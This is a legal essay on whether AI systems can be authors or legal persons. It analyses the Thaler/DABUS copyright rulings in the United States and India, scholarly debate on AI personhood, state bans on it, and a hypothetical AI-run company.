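Abbott's stronger arguments concern chance. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), an appeals court said that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder may adopt the resulting slip of the hand "as his and copyright it". Courts have also protected news photographs that depended heavily on luck. Abbott argues in the petition that if Thaler took photographs at random all day, he would be the author of every one, so it is arbitrary to demand more control from someone who uses AI. The Department of Justice replied that nobody in the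 photography cases had named the camera as author. That is a good answer to Thaler, but it would be weaker against someone who types a prompt, looks through a hundred results and adopts one, much as the copyist adopts his slip.

The petition also relied on *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), in which the Supreme Court refused to consider a designer's methods or purposes. That case was about when the decoration on a useful article can be copyrighted, not who or what can be an author.

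### Whether machine-made work needs a copyright

The economic argument for recognizing AI authorship is that people will invest less in creative AI if anyone may copy what it makes. Millett replied that machines do not respond to incentives, which repeats Howell's mistake, but she also argued that people still have a reason to build and use AI because they can get copyright in works they make with it. She added that machines might one day respond to incentives, mentioned the android Data from *Star Trek*, and left the matter to Congress.

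Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues thought the stakes were much higher. They cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion a year in value, and warned that companies would move creative work abroad. But the estimate doesn't measure how much of that value depends on owning the output. Thaler's own petition undercuts the prediction that work would move abroad. In it, he observed that making works with AI became "a mainstream activity" between his application and 2025, when the Copyright Office was refusing to protect such output.

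The professors make a more practical point about films in their brief. Distributors want proof of who owns every part of a film, starting with the script, and a part that nobody owns could be a problem. Human authors would still have copyright in a script they wrote and in the way they selected and arranged the shots. But a rival might be free to copy a shot that came entirely from a machine.

The professors also argued on behalf of disabled artists. One signatory, the disabled veteran Elisa Shupe, finds she writes most effectively when she gives ChatGPT her ideas and lets it put them into words. Her case is harder than Thaler's because she plainly contributes something. It concerns how much a human author must do, a question that accepting machines as authors would not settle.

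On foreign competition, Thaler's reply brief cites Britain and China as countries that protect AI-generated works, but neither example requires a machine to be an author. Under the British statute, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court treated the user who had prompted the system as the author. Congress could give Thaler most of what he wants by copying the British rule, which would still name only people as authors.

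The argument against granting copyright to AI-generated pictures is that it would stop the public from freely copying them, with no benefit in return if people would make them anyway. The Copyright Office (2025) considered the arguments for new protection in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*. It had received more than 10,000 comments on AI, and about half addressed whether AI output can be copyrighted. Most of those commenters agreed that wholly machine-made material cannot be, and some feared that large amounts of it would leave people with less reason to create. The Office concluded that nobody had made the case for extending copyright to such material or creating a special right for it, which leaves it in the public domain, where anyone may use it.

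Leaving purely machine-made works free of copyright seems the better view on present evidence. Those who want a new monopoly ought to show that it would produce works the public would not otherwise get, and Thaler's side mostly showed that AI is valuable. Mixed works would still be difficult, however. A rule that protects the human part and frees the rest works well for a comic book with human text and machine-made pictures, but badly when a person and a machine have revised the same image so many times that nobody can say who contributed what.

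### The Supreme Court's refusal

Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court on October 9, 2025, asking whether a work can be copyrighted without "a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues (2025) supported him again in *Brief of Amici Curiae*. They argued that the lower court's reading disregarded the "spirit of the Copyright Act", according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025). In November, the justices asked the government for a response, according to the docket on SCOTUSblog.

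The government's lawyers described the dispute more narrowly than Thaler did, as one about an image "for which no human author had been identified". Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, called this a strategic reframing. Thaler's wording could have covered many people who use image generators, since they too may leave the traditional parts of authorship to the software, while the government's wording covered almost nobody but Thaler. The government's lawyers added that no appeals court had agreed with him, and that the Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material between March 2023 and January 2025.

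Thaler replied that courts could hardly have disagreed yet, because his was the first published refusal of its kind. He also said that he had denied only "traditional" human authorship, not that he had contributed at all. His letters contain that qualification, but by then the Office and two courts had accepted his statement that the machine worked alone.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, which means that fewer than four of the nine justices voted to take it. The refusal sets no precedent and does not endorse Millett's reasoning or her result. Her decision still binds federal trial judges in Washington, D.C., but courts elsewhere in the country may choose whether to follow it.

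The Copyright Office decides case by case whether people can copyright work they make with AI. In its 2025 report, the Office said that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output of current systems, but that people can copyright their own material if it remains perceptible in the output, as well as their creative arrangement or modification of the output. Jason Allen is challenging that approach in a federal court in Colorado. The Office had refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a prize-winning image he made with the image generator Midjourney using at least 624 prompts and revisions. He asked for judgment in August 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reported in January 2026 that the Office had responded that he was claiming expression Midjourney had created. Law360 had listed no ruling by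 June.

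## The ruling in the debate over AI legal personhood

On August 31, 2026, India's Copyright Office refused to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* with DABUS as its author. American judges had also ruled against Thaler, holding that the picture has no copyright because no human created it. India's Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, instead held that the picture is original and that the law would treat Thaler himself as its author. The application failed because Thaler would not name himself as the author.

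### India's decision

Under the Indian Copyright Act of 1957, the author of a computer-generated artistic work is "the person who causes the work to be created". Legal personality therefore matters in India in a way it did not in Howell's court. Pandit read "person" to mean a human being or a juristic person that the law already recognises, and DABUS is neither.

Thaler told the Office that DABUS had made the picture without a text prompt and without anyone intervening while it ran. But he also said that he had built and configured the system, taken the photographs it used, chosen thesaurus entries and sentences, and written descriptions linking the words to the photographs. Business Standard's *Copyright Office rejects AI system DABUS as author under Indian law* (2026) reports that Pandit thought this connected Thaler closely enough with this particular picture to make him its cause. Thaler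 had called his role "upstream" and DABUS the immediate cause, but Pandit found no such distinction in the statute. "Autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work," he wrote, in a passage that Thyagarajan quotes.

Howell had refused to consider a similar account because Thaler gave it too late. It might have failed in the United States anyway. The Indian test depends on who caused the work, while the American Copyright Office looks for human control over what the finished picture expresses. A person who builds a system and chooses its training material may have very little of that control.

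Pandit treated originality as a separate question about the picture. According to Business Standard's *AI Copyright* (2026), he looked for a minimum degree of creativity and found it in the arrangement of forms, colours and tones. He limited this finding to the application before him, according to *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India*, an analysis by the Indian intellectual property firm Intepat, so headlines saying that AI-generated work can get copyright in India slightly overstate it. He had seen no evidence of copying, which is weaker than finding that DABUS copied nothing.

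Thaler's side also compared DABUS with a company, which can be the author of a film under the Indian Act if it is the producer. Pandit replied that producers have this status because they are the business and creative minds behind a film, and that nobody had shown DABUS to be anything similar. His stronger answer is that a film company is already a legal person before it makes a film, so the rule on films does not give legal personhood to something that lacks it.

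The comparison with Hindu idols fails for the same reason. Indian law can treat an idol as a juristic person, with a human suing on its behalf. Intepat says that Thaler's side did not press this argument, but Pandit addressed it anyway. He reasoned that a representative needs somebody to represent, and that DABUS has no legal capacity apart from the people who control it. He left it to Parliament to decide whether AI systems should ever have legal personality. Even if Parliament made DABUS a person, DABUS would not automatically become the picture's author, because Pandit found that Thaler caused the work to be created.

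Thaler's claim to own the copyright, as he had framed it, also failed. In India the author is normally the first owner, and a transfer needs a signed document, which DABUS could not supply. Thaler could probably have obtained an Indian copyright by correcting the form. At a hearing in June 2026 the Office offered to let him name himself as author, but he declined to do so unless it also recognised DABUS as the picture's "generator". Pandit rejected that condition but left open whether a future applicant could add a neutral note on how a work was made.

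Thaler both built DABUS and ran it, so Pandit never had to choose between the company that trains an image generator and the customer who uses it as the author. The decision therefore does not make every AI developer the author of its system's output. Thaler has appealed. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that on November 26, 2026 the Delhi High Court asked the Registrar to respond and scheduled the case for March 2027.

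### Sentience as a reason for rights

Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge in New York, treats Thaler's defeat as an early sign of harder cases to come. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest (2024) describes his attempt to register a picture with DABUS as its author, but her footnote cites *Thaler v. Vidal*, the patent case. Howell had ruled on the picture eight months before the paper appeared, and Thaler's application listed the Creativity Machine as the author. Forrest pairs the case with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book that Kris Kashtanova illustrated with Midjourney. She says that the Copyright Office revoked the comic's registration, but the Office replaced it with a narrower one covering the text and the arrangement of the pages.

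These slips do not undermine Forrest's main point about the two disputes, that they depended on "statutory interpretation, not the legal status of AI". That is a fair reading of Howell, who set aside the question of sentient machines in a footnote. Forrest's own argument, about what people would owe to a sentient machine, does not rely on the ruling.

She argues that American law has never had a fixed definition of a person. It has denied rights to many human beings and granted them to companies, so it could also include AI. If people cannot tell whether a system is sentient, she thinks "the ethical tie" should go to the AI. She would still limit its rights because, for example, an AI with unlimited freedom of speech might flood people with manipulative falsehoods.

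Forrest defines sentience as a combination of intelligence, including the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and awareness of oneself and one's place in the world. This definition is unusual because it does not require the system to feel anything. A machine could plan well and describe itself accurately without being able to suffer, and cruelty to an animal is wrong because the animal suffers. Her tie-breaking rule is most persuasive for modest protections against mistreatment, which would burden people little if the machine turned out to feel nothing, and much less persuasive for rights to property or free speech.

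Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, accepts that consciousness could matter but thinks there is no evidence that any existing system has it. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), he warns against mistaking fluent speech for conscious experience. He also finds the comparison with the emancipation of slaves and women "powerful but perilous", because those were human beings whose suffering was never in real doubt. He does not rule out recognition permanently, and thinks the law might have to be reconsidered if a machine showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

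### Liability and the comparison with companies

The other common argument for AI personhood is practical. Companies are legal persons because it is convenient to have one entity that can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but nothing came of the idea.

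Chesterman argues that most legal systems could grant AI systems legal personality, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. He worries about accountability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect damages from the car, which owns nothing. Business doesn't require the change either, since American law already gives effect to contracts made by software without treating the software as a party.

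Compulsory insurance might answer part of this objection, since a car with a large enough policy could pay. But the law can just as easily require the car's owner or manufacturer to buy insurance, so the need to compensate victims does not by itself justify making the car a legal person. Chesterman's argument does not rely on Thaler's cases, and they would add little to it, because whether a picture has a copyright has no bearing on who should pay for a crash.

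In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), the lawyer John Ehrett, a former Senate counsel, reaches a similar conclusion from more conservative premises. He never cites Thaler, and he expects advocates of AI rights to build on two other lines of American cases.

Part of the debate concerns free speech for companies, which the Supreme Court extended in *Citizens United* in 2010. The parents of a teenager who killed himself after talking to a chatbot sued its maker, Character.AI. The company's lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects speech and "not just human speakers". In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. Ehrett fears that if companies win this argument, almost anything an AI system does could count as its owner's protected expression.

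Howell's ruling does not establish that words without a human author cannot be anyone's speech, so it does not answer Character.AI's First Amendment argument. Copyright law determines who may stop others from copying a text, not whether the government may suppress it. For example, the First Amendment protects a person who reads aloud a poem long out of copyright.

The second line of cases concerns animals. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, arguing that their self-awareness and intelligence made them persons. An appeals court refused because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Ehrett would apply the same reasoning to AI. He adds that, unlike with a chimpanzee, nobody knows where an AI person would begin and end. If a chatbot causes harm, the responsible entity could be the chat interface or the underlying model, which runs in many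 data centres at once.

A familiar weakness of the argument from duties, which Chesterman also notes, is that babies and people in comas are persons even though they have no legal duties. Ehrett replies that personhood comes from belonging to the human community, not from each individual's abilities. That explains why a baby is a person, but it also means that chimpanzees and machines are excluded because they are not human, rather than because they cannot bear duties. Forrest would ask why being human should matter.

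Ehrett has a better argument against basing personhood on intelligence. If personhood depends on cognitive ability, people with intellectual disabilities could seem to be lesser persons. The case for AI rights would therefore be stronger if it rested on something other than test scores.

### The case for legal identity

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for AI rights among these works. It distinguishes two ways the law could make an AI system a person.

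The first is "fictional" personhood, the kind that companies have. A legislature creates such persons for its own purposes and can change their rights or dissolve them. They also place rivers and Hindu idols in this category. When the law makes an idol a person, in practice it appoints human caretakers who can sue on the idol's behalf.

The second is "legal identity", which human beings have. The state recognises someone who already exists, and that recognition brings rights the state may not take away for convenience, such as the right to life, due process and freedom from slavery. They argue that the holder need not be biological, so a machine could in principle qualify. They also reject the idea that an AI system might start with a company's legal status and later earn legal identity, since the two statuses have different sources.

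They think today's systems should remain objects in law, but they tentatively favour legal identity for some hypothetical future systems that closely resemble human beings. They argue that the law would become incoherent if it went on treating such systems as things, for instance when people wanted to marry their companion robots, free them or leave them money. They do not argue that these systems would be conscious or would suffer.

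This argument is weaker than it first appears. A law that forbids people to marry robots may be unpopular or even cruel, but it is not contradictory. The law has long refused to let people leave money directly to their pets, and lawyers work around that rule. Alexander and colleagues concede something similar about accidents, where they find treating a chatbot as an object awkward but not incoherent. To show that the law would be wrong to refuse marriages to robots, they would probably need the claims about machine welfare that they set out to avoid.

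Copyright is one of their examples of strain. They suggest that if a court can find an AI system's output "transformative", meaning that it adds something new to the works it draws on, it is odd to deny that the system is an author. They rely on recent cases about training AI and on the monkey photographs, rather than on Thaler. But whether a picture differs from earlier ones is a separate question from who made it, as Pandit's decision shows. An American judge can likewise accept that a picture is new and still find that it has no author.

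Alexander and colleagues also conflate holding a copyright with being recognised as a work's author, two ideas that Thaler's litigation helps to separate. They say that legal persons of either kind can be authors or inventors, but a company cannot be an inventor under American patent law. Giving an AI system legal identity would therefore let it own copyrights without making it the author of anything, unless Congress also changed the human authorship requirement.

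### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI while scholars still debate it. Utah's H.B. 249, which Alexander and colleagues cite, became law in 2024 and forbids government bodies in the state to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, animals, plants or bodies of water. Idaho passed a shorter ban in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023. The inclusion of natural features alongside AI in these laws suggests that legislators were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of rivers as about AI.

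Ohio's House Bill 469, which state representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in late 2025, is much more ambitious. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and deny them "the status of person or any form of legal personhood". They could not marry, serve as a company's officers, directors or managers, or own property of any kind, including intellectual property. An AI system's owner or user would be responsible for harm it causes, as would its developer where product liability law requires. The bill had not become law when Ehrett wrote about it in April 2026, and it lapses at the end of December unless the legislature passes it.

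Ehrett supports the bill's aims but thinks its definition of AI is broad enough to include a calculator. He also objects that nobody passes laws declaring that hammers are not persons, so a law denying that machines are conscious may make the idea more credible. The clause on sentience has a further problem, since a legislature can decide how courts must treat a machine but cannot settle by vote whether the machine feels anything.

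None of these measures would have changed the result for Thaler. He wanted the copyright for himself, so Ohio's ban on AI ownership would not have blocked his claim. Repealing every such law would not have helped him either, because federal law governs copyright and his picture had no human author.

### A company run by an AI

Suppose a state instead lets an AI system run a new company that sells pictures, with no human directors or managers. The state would first have to change its company law. Delaware, for example, the legal home of many large American companies, has long required every director of a corporation to be a natural person.

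The company first buys the copyright in a photograph from the woman who took it, and she signs a transfer. The company can now sue people who copy the photograph, but the woman is still the photograph's author. The AI system that negotiated the purchase owns nothing, because the company is the legal person.

Next, the company hires a human illustrator. When he draws a poster as part of his job, the company is legally the poster's author from the start, even though no human manages the company. The poster qualifies for copyright because a human drew it.

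Then the AI system makes a picture by itself, without anyone prompting it, choosing among its results or editing them. The company asks the Copyright Office to register the picture and truthfully explains how it was made. Under the Thaler rulings, the Office must refuse. The company can own copyrights and can even be an author in law, but this picture has no copyright to own. Owning the AI system or calling it an employee doesn't change that. If the illustrator later paints over part of the picture, the company may have a copyright in what he added, but anyone may copy the rest.

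The state could not easily fix this. Federal copyright displaces the copyright that states once gave under their common law, as Judge Millett explains in a passage of the D.C. Circuit's opinion reprinted in Picker's casebook *Copyright* (2025). In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court reasoned that states may not give special protection to the kinds of work that Congress covers, even when a particular example has no federal copyright, because they could then take back what Congress had left to the public. That reasoning counts against an argument the state might make, that it can create its own right in a picture without an author because such a picture falls outside the federal system.

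In the same case, the court enforced a licence against a customer who had bought a database of telephone listings, although it assumed that the listings had no copyright. Our imaginary company could likewise sell access to its picture on condition that buyers do not copy it. That condition would bind the buyers, but not a stranger who found the picture online.

Making the AI system itself a legal person would not change the answer. The system could then buy the photograph in its own name, but the picture it made would still lack a human creator. The company might fare better in India, where authorship depends on which "person" caused the work. A company is a person, so one that had built the system and supplied its material could argue that it was the author. Pandit did not have to decide that, because in Thaler's case the person behind the machine was a human being, not a company.
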